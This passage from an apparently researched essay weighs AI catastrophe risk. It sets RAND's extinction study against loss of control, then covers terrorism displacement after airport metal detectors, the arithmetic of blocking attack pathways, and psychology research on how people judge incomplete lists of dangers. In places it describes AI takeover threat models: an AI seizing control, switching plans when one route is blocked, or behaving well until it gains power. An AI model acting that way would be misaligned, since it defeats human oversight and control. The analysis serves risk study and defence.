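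The example is rather favourable to the Observatory. The figure leaves out those who died in the preceding days of fighting, and a German army was already in the country to enforce the surrender. The Blitz killed more than 40,000 people in Britain, a larger share of the population, and Britain fought on. The Dutch did get their country back five years later, but with the help of allies whom Germany had not defeated. If an AI took control everywhere, there would be no such allies. The Observatory also doesn't need the exact ratio, only the claim that taking control requires far fewer deaths than killing everyone, which practically every conquest in history supports.

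One commenter complained that this moves the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately limited its question to extinction. A study shouldn't be blamed for leaving other questions unanswered, but loss of control also affects the answer to RAND's own question. An AI in control could cause extinction by any means, without the deadline that a surprise attack imposes. The isolated communities that survive the disease in Vermeer's scenario would have to stay hidden from it forever.

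Suppose an AI has a 0.1% chance of killing everybody in a direct attack and a 5% chance of taking control without one, and that half of those takeovers eventually end in extinction. The takeovers then contribute a 2.5% chance of extinction, 25 times as much as direct attacks. These numbers are invented, and an AI in control might well leave people alive, but the example shows how a study of direct attacks could be entirely correct and still miss most of the extinction risk.

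The choice of standard also matters to people who don't expect extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that when insiders give their odds of "doom", some mean the death of every human, while others include wider kinds of collapse. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a paper in *Science*, lists an irreversible loss of human control as an extreme risk in its own right. Another commenter on the Observatory's reply suggested asking sceptics roughly how many people an AI could kill at most. Someone who answers "perhaps a hundred million" can see a reason to act while still doubting extinction.

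RAND has since used standards broader than extinction. In *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-authored, participants played the president's top security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Vermeer's next paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), starts from an AI that threatens "human well-being or government continuity". But it would be difficult to repeat the extinction study with loss of control as the standard, because there is no agreed equivalent of Vermeer's list of four capabilities. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control.

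### What three pathways can tell us about the rest

A survey like RAND's can correct particular beliefs. For example, someone who worried about AI mainly because it might cause human extinction by launching the world's nuclear weapons has good reason to worry less about that outcome. Finding a single workable pathway would also be enough to show that the danger is real, but ruling out pathways can't show that there is no danger unless the list is complete.

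Still, Vermeer's conclusion has more support than the Observatory's first objection suggests, because the results for the tested pathways are some evidence about the others. Nuclear war and pandemics are famous threats because they are among the worst anyone has thought of. If even these would probably leave survivors, most less famous threats probably would too. Any plan for extinction would also have to deal with people in remote places, which was the main obstacle the team found.

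This evidence is much weaker for pathways that nobody has thought of. A careful survey in 1930 of ways to destroy a city would have covered artillery, bombers and fire, and would probably have concluded that destroying one takes a large force and a lot of time. Physicists discovered nuclear fission eight years later. RAND's own study gives reason for the same caution, because the gases avoid the obstacle of distance that makes the other two pathways so hard.

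The RAND authors acknowledge that a capable adversary might realistically combine methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. If one disaster spares one person in 10,000, about 800,000 people survive. If a second independently spares one in 100 of them, about 8,000 are left. But if the same remote communities escape both disasters, the second adds few deaths. Assessing each pathway separately doesn't show which of these two cases is more realistic.

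Researchers cannot check their conclusions about human extinction against past cases, because there are none. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on possible causes, warns of "deep uncertainty and methodological challenges". One of the RAND authors, Alvin Moon, has since helped to develop a method that relies less on imagining particular attacks. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of risk from mathematical models that ecologists use for populations and ecosystems. Such indicators could in principle give a warning without anyone having to guess the AI's plan, if AI systems resemble living populations closely enough for the models to apply.

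## Airport metal detectors and what blocking one pathway does to the total risk

Economists have tried to count the attacks a patch prevents when the attackers are human, which nobody can do for an AI that doesn't exist yet. In January 1973, American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors. This patched one pathway, hijacking a plane, but did nothing to stop someone from kidnapping a diplomat instead.

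### What the detectors did

Metal detectors worked against hijacking. Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijackings*, reports that the authorities caught every American hijacker from 1973 to 1976, compared with only 15% in 1968, and that hijackings fell substantially. Metal detectors may not explain all of this change, because the share caught had already risen to 60% by 1972. Landes also considered whether hijacking was a fad that would have faded anyway. But Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, also concluded, using a different statistical method, that people made fewer new attempts once they faced metal detectors and police at the checkpoints.

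The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied what terrorists did instead. They reasoned that a terrorist group, like a business, has limited money and people, and will switch to a similar kind of attack when one kind requires more of either. They tested this in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Their model predicts the number of each type of attack from the recent numbers of every type, and estimates how much the numbers shifted after a new policy began. Modelling the types together allowed them to detect a rise in one type that accompanied a fall in another.

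After airports installed the detectors, hijackings fell while assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking rose, which suggests displacement. *UN Conventions, Technology and Retaliation in the Fight against Terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) had earlier found the same pattern for hostage-taking. Yet in another paper from that year, Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) called metal detectors the most successful of four policies they tested, ahead of tighter embassy security, tougher American laws and the 1986 air strike on Libya, so a measure can be the best one available and still shift attackers to other methods.

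The best available figures on the net effect come from Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*. They searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven sufficiently sound evaluations of counter-terrorism policies, five of which covered airport security. CrimeSolutions' *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings*, a page on a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention measures, gives the pooled results. Better airport security led to about 6.25 fewer hijackings per period (typically three months) and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined change was not statistically significant. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* similarly describes the substitution as one for one, with the total number of incidents unchanged.

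CrimeSolutions rates airport metal detectors "Promising", and the rating applies only to hijackings. Someone who reads only the rating could conclude that the detectors reduced terrorism, but the same page doesn't support that conclusion.

Concluding that the detectors achieved nothing would be equally wrong. An assassination and the capture of a full airliner each count as one incident, so the total could stay the same while the harm rose or fell. "Not statistically significant" also means only that the data can't distinguish the effect from zero. The five studies are less independent than they look, because Enders, Sandler or Cauley worked on four of them, and those four relied mainly on versions of one chronology of terrorist incidents. Other attacks may have increased after 1973 partly for political reasons that no statistical model fully captures.

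Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, revisited the question with a different database. They followed groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived, and looked at changes in their methods, targets and weapons. They found displacement in some respects and improvement in others.

### Displacement is not inevitable

There is far more evidence on ordinary crime, and it is more encouraging. A 2009 review by Guerette and Bowers collected 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit in a particular situation, which allowed 574 separate checks for side effects. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the measure hadn't targeted, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. One explanation is that offenders don't know exactly where a new measure stops,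 so they avoid more places than they need to.

Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, reached a similar conclusion about police work concentrated on small areas. They call displacement "far from inevitable" and think a diffusion of benefits is more likely.

These reviews are strong evidence against routinely assuming that blocked attackers just find another way. But researchers can find displacement only where they look for it, and a burglar who took up online fraud would probably not appear in a study of burglary in the next street. Many of the offenders are also opportunists, and someone who steals a car because it is unlocked may go home if it is locked.

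The same distinction applies to hijackers. Some hijacked American planes to get to Cuba, and kidnapping a diplomat would not have got them there. A terrorist group that wanted hostages and publicity could get both in other ways.

Even determined attackers don't always move where people expect. Enders and Sandler (2005), in *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*, examined more than 12,000 incidents between 1968 and 2003 and found no general shift of terrorism from rich countries to poor ones after the attacks of September 11, 2001, though many people had assumed that better security in rich countries would cause one. They did find a shift from Europe and Africa to the Middle East and Asia, especially in attacks on American targets. They wrote that American security measures had "secured America, but not necessarily Americans". These findings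 were preliminary, since they had little more than two years of data from after September 11.

They also point out that a lack of displacement can be bad news, because terrorists who value a target highly enough will keep attacking it despite the new defences.

An AI that had escaped control and was pursuing a goal would presumably resemble the terrorist group more than the car thief. But this is a guess about its motives, and a less single-minded system might well give up if its first plan failed.

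### The arithmetic of remaining risk

Simple arithmetic shows how much a patch reduces the total risk under different assumptions. All the probabilities below are invented for illustration.

Suppose there are five independent pathways to catastrophe, each with a 4% chance of happening, so that whether one happens doesn't change the probability of the others. The chance of avoiding all five is 0.96⁵, or 81.5%, which makes the total risk 18.5%. If a patch completely closes one pathway, the chance of avoiding the other four is 84.9%, and the total risk falls to 15.1%.

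Now suppose all five pathways share a step, and a better defence at that step halves the chance of each. Every pathway is still open, but the total risk drops to 9.6%.

The result is very different if one pathway dominates. With three independent pathways at 30%, 1% and 1%, the total risk is 31.4%, and closing the first cuts it to 2.0%. A listener who wants to patch the pathway in the story is nearly right if the story is about the first pathway. Closing either of the others would barely change the total risk.

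In both examples, closing one pathway leaves the others exactly as likely as before. That assumption is more realistic for accidents than for adversaries. Fixing the brakes on a delivery van doesn't make a factory fire more likely. But the 4% for each pathway combines the chance that the adversary tries it with the chance that the attempt works. If one pathway closes, the adversary can put its effort into another, which raises the figure for that one.

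The pathways also aren't independent, because they have a common cause. Suppose there is a 4% chance that somebody builds a hostile AI capable of carrying out all five plans, and otherwise no danger. Each pathway still has a 4% chance of working, but the total risk is now 4% instead of 18.5%, because all five depend on the same AI. Closing one pathway, or even four, leaves the risk at 4%. Only closing all five or not building the AI would reduce it. So treating the pathways as independent can exaggerate both the danger and the value of closing any one of them.

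More realistically, an adversary that plans will compare its options and choose the best. Suppose it has time for one attempt, and its three options would succeed 50%, 45% and 40% of the time. It takes the first, so the risk is 50%. If a patch completely blocks that option, the adversary takes the second, and the risk falls by only five percentage points, to 45%.

| Invented example | Risk at the start | Most likely pathway closed | Every pathway halved |
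|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent pathways at 4% | 18.5% | 15.1% | 9.6% |
| Independent pathways at 30%, 1% and 1% | 31.4% | 2.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversary takes the best of 50%, 45% and 40% | 50% | 45% | 25% |

### When patches add up

If an adversary always takes the pathway most likely to succeed, blocking that pathway reduces the risk by the difference between its chance of success and that of the second-best pathway. When the best pathway has a 50% chance of success, blocking it cuts the risk to 5% if the second-best has a 5% chance, but only to 45% if the second-best has a 45% chance. Patching therefore works well when one pathway is much easier than the rest. People who want to find the easiest ways to cause a catastrophe and make them difficult are relying on such a gap.

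Patching also works when there are few enough pathways to close them all. In the example with three options, the patches reduce the risk from 50% to 45%, then to 40%, then to zero. The final patch reduces the risk by eight times as much as either of the others, but only because the others are already in place. Someone who stopped after two patches would conclude that patching hardly helps, and would miss the large gain from the third.

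A patch reduces the total risk more when it is harder for the adversary to switch pathways. Suppose the adversary has already prepared for the first pathway when the patch arrives, and preparing for the second gives people a one-in-three chance of discovering the adversary and shutting it down. The adversary's chance of success is then two-thirds of 45%, or 30%, so the patch lowers the risk by 20 percentage points instead of five. Terrorists who moved from hijacking to other hostage-taking could keep most of their people and weapons, so switching was probably easy. An AI that had spent months cultivating human helpers for one plan might lose more by switching, though one that could prepare several plans at once would not.

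When the alternatives are numerous, similar and easy to reach, it's best to patch a step they share. Halving every option in the example cuts the risk by 25 points, five times as much as closing the best one. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) draws a related distinction for terrorism between defensive measures, which make attacks more expensive or less likely to succeed, and proactive ones, which include capturing the terrorists. Metal detectors protect planes, but imprisoning terrorists prevents them from taking over embassies as well as hijacking planes.

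DNA screening and platform checks also act on shared steps, and RAND's list of four capabilities is an attempt to find more of them. But if the defence at a shared step fails, every pathway that uses that step becomes easier at once.

### Defences where the harm is done

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for defending the world against AI instead of trying to make every AI safe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society greatly, but over decades, and think people can remain in control of it without a technical breakthrough.

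Narayanan and Kapoor begin with misuse by people. A criminal trying to trick an employee into revealing a password may ask an AI to read public profiles and write a friendly email. Neither request is malicious, and the AI can't tell whether the email is marketing or fraud. Agreeing to every such request would help criminals, but refusing them all would make the AI useless to honest people. So Narayanan and Kapoor put the main defences "downstream" of the AI, where the attack would do its damage. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. For biological attacks, they recommend checks on the purchase of materials.

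They then extend the argument to an AI that acts against its makers' wishes. Protecting power stations and fixing security holes would help against that too, they say, because the AI would have to attack the same targets. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable but think people can prevent a capable system from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think this is hopeless and concentrate on the system's goals.

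The word "downstream" covers two kinds of defence, one much more valuable than the other. An email filter blocks one way into a company, but an attacker can still try the telephone. Manual controls at a waterworks keep the water running however the attacker got into the computers. They act on a step that every cyberattack on the water supply shares, including attacks nobody has thought of, so nobody has to list the pathways. This is the best answer to the complaint that patching is endless, though protection like this still has to be repeated for electricity, food, hospitals and everything else people need to stay alive.

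Narayanan and Kapoor oppose the main alternative, restricting who can have powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and that if many services depended on a few approved systems, one flaw could compromise all of them. In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call such restrictions brittle because they rely on "a single chokepoint", and prefer to spread defences across society. They are right to warn against relying on one step that many paths to harm share, but a chokepoint that sometimes fails can still prevent a lot of harm, so their warning is a reason to add other defences to the restrictions.

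The follow-up also makes two admissions that weaken its case. Its optimism about the economy rests on how slowly organizations adopt new technology, but it grants that an attacker doesn't have to go through that process. Hospitals, schools and power companies do have to go through it to get the defences they need. The follow-up also admits that governments have so far done little to build these defences, and the sixteen years of American guidance on DNA screening support this.

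### The pathway nobody listed

The standard objection is that a superintelligence would find a pathway that isn't on anyone's list, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect of any AI with some channel to the world. In the example with three options, this adds a fourth, and the general risk after all three patches equals the fourth's chance of success. If that chance is 5%, the patches have cut the risk from 50% to 5%, but if it is 48%, they have cut the risk by only two points. We can't learn which figure is closer to the truth by working on the listed pathways.

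Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the second figure assumes an AI far cleverer than people who have AI tools of their own, and they doubt that this idea makes sense. They accept that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. But they think relatively few real tasks are like that, and they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, defenders with good tools should be able to find most of the pathways that an attacker can. If defending a civilization is more like chess, the defenders will be as outmatched as a novice playing the champion.

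A critic can reject this picture and still want the defences. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, calls the claim that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong". But it says the essay's policy conclusions may be correct, and it argues against slowing work on defence.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will bring the two camps together. Some of the disagreement does seem open to testing, however:

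- *How much do defenders miss?* A team with good AI tools could write down every way it can find to attack a simulated company or power grid, and seal the list. Researchers could then let a stronger AI attack the simulation and count how many of its successful attacks were on the list. If the share fell steadily as the attacking AI improved, that would support the objection.
- *How cheaply do AIs switch?* Researchers could block an AI agent's preferred route in a test and measure how often it succeeds by another one, and how long that takes. This would be the metal-detector study in a laboratory, with the advantage that researchers could repeat it.
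- *Do defences spread quickly enough?* The useful measurement is the time between the appearance of a new method of attack and the day when most hospitals and utilities can withstand it.
- *Does good behaviour in small matters predict good behaviour in large ones?* Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to weed out dangerous systems before giving them important work. That fails if a system can behave well until it has enough power, and they acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models.

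None of these tests could completely settle the question, because a simulated power grid has fewer ways in than the real world, and a future AI may be much more capable than any researchers have tested. The results could still change a reasonable person's view somewhat in either direction.

Much of the policy doesn't have to wait for the results. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that three of their four groups of proposals, which include early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth includes encouraging companies to release AI models that anyone can download and run. They concede that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, but cautiously recommend it for now while staying ready to change course. Unlike most policies, this one can't be fully reversed when the evidence changes, because a government can't recall a model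 that thousands of people have already copied.

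## Experiments on incomplete lists and partial remedies

The whack-a-mole problem rests on the assumption that listeners underestimate the risk from pathways nobody has listed. Psychologists have studied similar judgments since the 1970s, in experiments about cars, insurance policies, carbon taxes and drug advertisements. None of the experiments in this section tested AI risk, so they can only suggest how someone might react to an AI pathway.

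### The car that won't start

The closest parallel, and one of the oldest, is an experiment in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) on why a car might fail to start. A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to sort a system's possible failures into branches. The full tree in this experiment had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused.

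Other participants saw a tree with three of the six named branches missing. The instructions warned them that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". If they had thought of the missing branches, they would have counted those failures under "all other problems".

They moved only a small part of them. The researchers give the figures in a later chapter, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*:

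| Group | Number of people | Share given to "other" | Share that would match the full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full list | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel system or engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full list | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

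Students who saw the full list blamed 39% of failures on the starting system, the ignition and mischief. For students whose list omitted those branches, "other" should have been 39 percentage points higher, but it was about six points higher. They assigned the rest to the remaining branches, so the battery's share, for example, was 43% instead of 26%.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same short list, though the gap could be partly luck because there were so few mechanics. In a later experiment, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also less biased, but they didn't adjust fully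 either.

In a second study, the researchers replicated the result and also asked how likely the car was to fail to start for any reason. People who saw a short list gave lower estimates. This is the experiment's closest parallel to the whack-a-mole problem, because leaving causes off the list made the overall danger look smaller.

The full list can show only whether people's estimates were consistent, since nobody checked it against repair records. The short-list groups probably gave too little weight to the missing causes, and the full-list group probably gave too much to causes that had their own line. Slovic and colleagues report that people attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when it appeared as two branches instead of one.

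If the result carries over to AI, someone who hears about mail-order DNA "and many other ways" will underestimate how likely the other ways are, even if nobody proposes a patch. Someone who hears several pathways should rate the general risk higher. But the experiment doesn't suggest that a speaker would do better to name no pathways, because it compared short lists with long ones and never tested having no list. People also already know that cars sometimes fail to start, whereas a listener who hears no AI pathway may not see any danger.

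### Why people neglect what isn't on the list

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility.

Availability is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A person looking at a branch marked "battery" thinks of batteries, but nothing on the page brings the ignition to mind. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to. If the starting system has no branch, a participant may think of a faulty starter but count it under "battery" because it is more or less an electrical problem. Credibility is trust in whoever drew the tree. A participant may assume that an expert would have listed the important causes, so anything missing must be minor.

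All three could affect an AI pathway, but they call for different replies. If the problem is availability, the speaker has to supply more pathways, since asking the listener to think of some may not be enough. Mehle, in *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*, asked experts and novices to list possible causes of a car fault. Both groups had trouble producing a complete list, and both were overconfident that their list included the true cause. And if Nielsen is right that some pathways take superhuman intelligence to find, prompting will not bring those to mind.

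Ambiguity would be less of a worry. A listener who hears about an AI hacking a waterworks may take the story to represent every cyberattack. He would then consider more of the danger than the story mentions, and his patch might be broader too.

Credibility is the most awkward explanation for people who warn about AI, because listeners are often right to trust the list. We expect people to lead with their best example. A doctor who says a drug can cause liver damage "and other problems" has probably told us the worst one. A speaker who leaves out the most workable pathways for fear of helping someone carry them out breaks this convention, and listeners can't know that unless the speaker tells them. Participants in the car experiment were warned that the list was incomplete, but not that the omissions were large.

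### Spelling out the danger

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a general account of findings like these in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, whereas standard probability theory assigns them to the events themselves, however they are described. Spelling out the parts of an event, which psychologists call unpacking it, generally makes the event seem more likely.

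In one of their experiments, Stanford students judged what share of deaths have natural causes. Students who judged natural causes as a single category gave an average of 58%. Others judged the parts separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes. These estimates add up to 73% for the same set of deaths.

This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's warning about the conjunction fallacy, which concerns extra steps within one pathway. An extra pathway on a list can only make it more likely that at least one of the listed pathways happens. Both kinds of detail tend to raise people's estimates. The increase is always a mistake for extra steps, but for extra pathways it may either correct an earlier underestimate or go too far.

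Support theory therefore predicts that someone who hears of five ways to lose control of an AI will judge a catastrophe more likely than someone who hears only that it could happen "somehow". The theory doesn't show whose estimate is more accurate, and a sceptic could fairly use it to argue that long lists of scenarios frighten people more than they should.

*Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993) found that people can offer more for insurance against a single named cause of death than for insurance against all causes. People asked about flight insurance that covered only death from terrorism offered $14.12 on average, while those asked about cover for death from any reason offered $12.03. The second policy includes terrorism, so it can't be worth less. People also offered more for hospital insurance covering "any disease or accident"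 than for a policy covering any reason. The purchases were hypothetical, but the paper gives examples from real insurance markets that suggest the same effects.

This suggests that hearing about one AI pathway makes people more alarmed, at least at first. "An AI could order a plague by mail" may alarm people more than "an AI could kill us", although the second includes the first. But that alarm may depend on the specific story. If a traveller wants insurance because of terrorism, a guarantee against terrorism might remove most of the demand without drawing any more attention to other causes of death. That would explain how a fix for one AI pathway could seem to settle the whole question. This is conjecture, since Johnson and colleagues didn't test how people reacted once the threat of terrorism was removed.

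Unpacking can lower estimates instead of raising them when the examples are unusual, as Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004). People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" to be less likely than death from disease. The unusual examples apparently drew their attention away from common ones, such as cancer and heart disease. Similarly, if the main example of AI risk is a self-improving molecular machine, a listener who had been vaguely worried about hacking and weapons might end up thinking the whole danger less likely.

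### Spelling out the ways it could fail

The same theory applies to the listener's side of the exchange. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, note that unpacking an event generally raises its judged probability, while unpacking the alternatives lowers it. For an AI catastrophe, the alternatives are all the ways it could fail to happen. "The DNA company might refuse the order, the bank might freeze the account, or the courier might open the parcel" should therefore sound more reassuring than "The plan might not work", though it is the same possibility split into three parts.

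Naming a pathway together with its patch thus adds some detail to both the danger and the defence, and support theory alone doesn't predict which will have more effect. If the speaker gives one pathway and the listener thinks of four patches for it, the patches might outweigh it. Replying with more pathways then makes psychological sense, even if it looks evasive, because the list of dangers needs as much detail as the list of defences.

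Reassurance can also backfire. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to show that burying nuclear waste in a salt bed is safe by listing the ways radioactivity could escape and explaining why each is improbable. The audience may go home thinking, "I didn't realize there were that many things that could go wrong." Slovic and colleagues also describe a real case from the 1970s, when molecular biologists raised the remote risks of recombinant DNA research. The biologists got praise at first, but then the scarier scenarios attracted the most publicity, and they soon regretted raising the subject.

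A sceptic who publicly explains how to block ten pathways may leave the audience more worried than one who calls AI risk silly. RAND's study of three pathways could have this effect on some readers, since one of the three involved a gas that most of them had probably never considered.

### When a small remedy replaces a large one

Nobody has removed any of the causes of harm listed above. We need experiments on partial remedies to see what people conclude once someone has dealt with part of a danger.

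Flood control is a well-known example from outside the laboratory. According to research that Slovic and colleagues cite, dams and levees make floods rarer, but people feel safe behind them and build more on the flood plain. The floods that still get through destroy so much more that the average yearly loss is greater than before the dams. In the earlier arithmetic, blocking a pathway could at worst leave the risk unchanged, but here a defence that works as designed increases the total damage because people change what they do.

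Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax*, tested a milder version of this. A carbon tax is a powerful way to cut emissions, but it costs people money. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding or charging for any option. The nudge in this study would give households renewable electricity unless they opted out, and it would cut emissions by much less than the tax.

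Participants decided whether to introduce the tax, and some could also choose the nudge. They could choose both, so the nudge gave them no logical reason to reject the tax. Across six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking, support for the tax was lower when the nudge was available. The researchers think the nudge offers false hope that society can solve the problem without much cost.

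When participants learned how little the nudge would achieve, and the tax seemed less costly, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax. Support for the nudge itself didn't fall.

This suggests that when someone proposes a patch such as DNA screening, a speaker can say honestly how much of the general risk it would remove without turning the audience against it. But the experimenters could tell participants roughly how much carbon each policy would save, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

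The comparison also suggests that the whack-a-mole problem should be worst when the general remedy requires a large sacrifice. The nudge was attractive partly because the alternative was expensive. If the alternative to DNA screening is an international halt to the most advanced AI, which would mean giving up large benefits, screening gives people a welcome excuse to avoid the halt. They have less reason to rely on the patch when the general remedy is also inexpensive, such as funding more safety research.

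However, people can become less supportive of a tax without believing that the climate is safe. Some participants may have felt that one policy was enough to ask of people. Information about the nudge's small effect helped to remove the drop in support, which suggests that participants had overestimated that effect. But the main result is about support for policies, and the whack-a-mole problem is primarily about beliefs.

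### One action, then no more

The psychologist Elke Weber calls a related habit the single-action bias. People who worry about a risk tend to take one step against it and then stop, even if further steps would protect them more. In her account, they stop because the first step relieves the worry that had been driving them to act.

Weber's original evidence, reported in *Perception and Expectation of Climate Change* (1997), came from Illinois farmers. Those who expected the climate to change might alter how they farmed or priced their crops, or favour government action. They rarely did more than one of these, although a combination would presumably have protected them better. She has also pointed to radiologists who find one abnormality in a scan and miss a second.

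If the bias applies to AI, a DNA screening law could reduce a government's sense of urgency even if nobody there believed the law had solved the problem. Merely proposing the law could have the same effect on a listener, though proposing something surely relieves less worry than doing it.

But the farmers are weak evidence for a general bias. Weber observed their choices without assigning any of them to take a first step. A farmer who installs irrigation may stop there because irrigation is enough, or because he has run out of money. Experiments can distinguish these explanations from relief at having acted, but their results don't all agree.

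*Household Behaviour Crowds Out Support for Climate Change Policy When Sufficient Progress Is Perceived* (Werfel, 2017) provides evidence for the bias. Werfel surveyed thousands of people in Japan, where many households had saved electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. He asked a randomly chosen group to report their own energy-saving actions first. This group was then less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among those who had done more to save energy.

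Four years later Weber co-wrote a paper that limits the idea, *Moderating Spillover: Focusing on Personal Sustainable Behavior Rarely Hinders and Can Boost Climate Policy Support* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021). Someone who has given up flying may come to see himself as a person who cares about the climate, and so vote for climate policies. An official who has worked on DNA screening might likewise become more interested in AI risk.

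The single-action bias is therefore best treated as affecting some people in some circumstances, so a given patch may not use up the public's willingness to act.

### Remedies that make people worry more

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Many researchers have worried that people who hear about it will see less need to cut emissions. Geoengineering is closer to a patch than a nudge is, because it is meant to block the harm without addressing its source.

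Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) tested the worry in *Knowledge About Aerosol Injection Does Not Reduce Individual Mitigation Efforts*. More than 650 people had the chance to pay for emission cuts, and some of them first learned about spraying particles into the sky. Those people did more to cut emissions than the rest. A plausible but unproven reason is that spraying sounds like a desperate measure, so people infer that the situation is desperate. Fairbrother (2016), in *Geoengineering, Moral Hazard, and Trust in Climate Science*, gave a representative British sample a short introduction to the same technology. It had no effect on most people's willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy.

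Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017) surveyed 984 American adults for *The Influence of Learning About Carbon Dioxide Removal on Support for Mitigation Policies*. Reading about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air made climate change seem less threatening, and people who felt less threatened were less supportive of cutting emissions. The pattern was stronger among conservatives, though in some cases another effect of the same information partly offset it. Reading about planting forests did not make the threat seem smaller.

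The contrast may arise because people see a tidy machine that takes pollution back out as a solution, but see dimming the sun as another problem. If so, different AI patches would have different effects. "The companies should check their orders" is tidy and requires nothing of the listener, so it could well make the danger seem smaller. Buterin's ultraviolet lamps and virus sensors in every building might have the opposite effect, since few people would want to live in a world that needed them. But the studies differ in country, technology and what they measured, so this explanation could easily be wrong.

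### When more examples weaken the case

*The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) gives a reason not to respond to a patch by listing every pathway the speaker can think of. American drug advertisements have to mention serious side effects, and they usually mention common minor ones too. Across six experiments with a total of 3,059 participants, people who heard about both serious and minor side effects judged the drug's side effects to be less severe overall than people who heard only about the serious ones.

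People seem to average the severity of a drug's side effects rather than add them up. A drug that can cause a stroke and a dry mouth is slightly worse than one that can cause only a stroke, but the dry mouth brings the average down, so the drug seems less dangerous.

Support theory predicts that a longer list makes a danger seem larger, but the drug experiments found that it can make one seem smaller. These don't strictly conflict, because the students were estimating how probable something was, while the people who heard about the drugs were judging how bad a collection of effects was. Someone listening to a list of AI pathways probably makes both kinds of judgment, and may grow more confident that something will go wrong while picturing it as less terrible.

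A few strong pathways are probably more convincing than one, but adding weak ones probably weakens the case. An AI that causes a pandemic and an AI that cripples the power grid belong on the same list, but an AI that hires somebody to hold up a sign doesn't, even though that has happened. Sceptical listeners can also easily propose fixes for weak examples, and it's reasonable for them to start there.

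## Experiments on vivid accounts of AI risk

Researchers and campaigners have also tested messages about AI itself, mostly to find out what makes people worry or act. These studies measure worry fairly well, but they provide little evidence on whether a vivid account makes the danger look easy to prevent. This matters for the whack-a-mole problem because a listener who can clearly picture an attack may find it just as easy to picture someone stopping it.

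### One victim or many

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* (Ward et al., 2024) summarizes an experiment that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. Ward and colleagues wrote short stories about dangers such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to convey the size of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and reported their concern about AI risks before and after.

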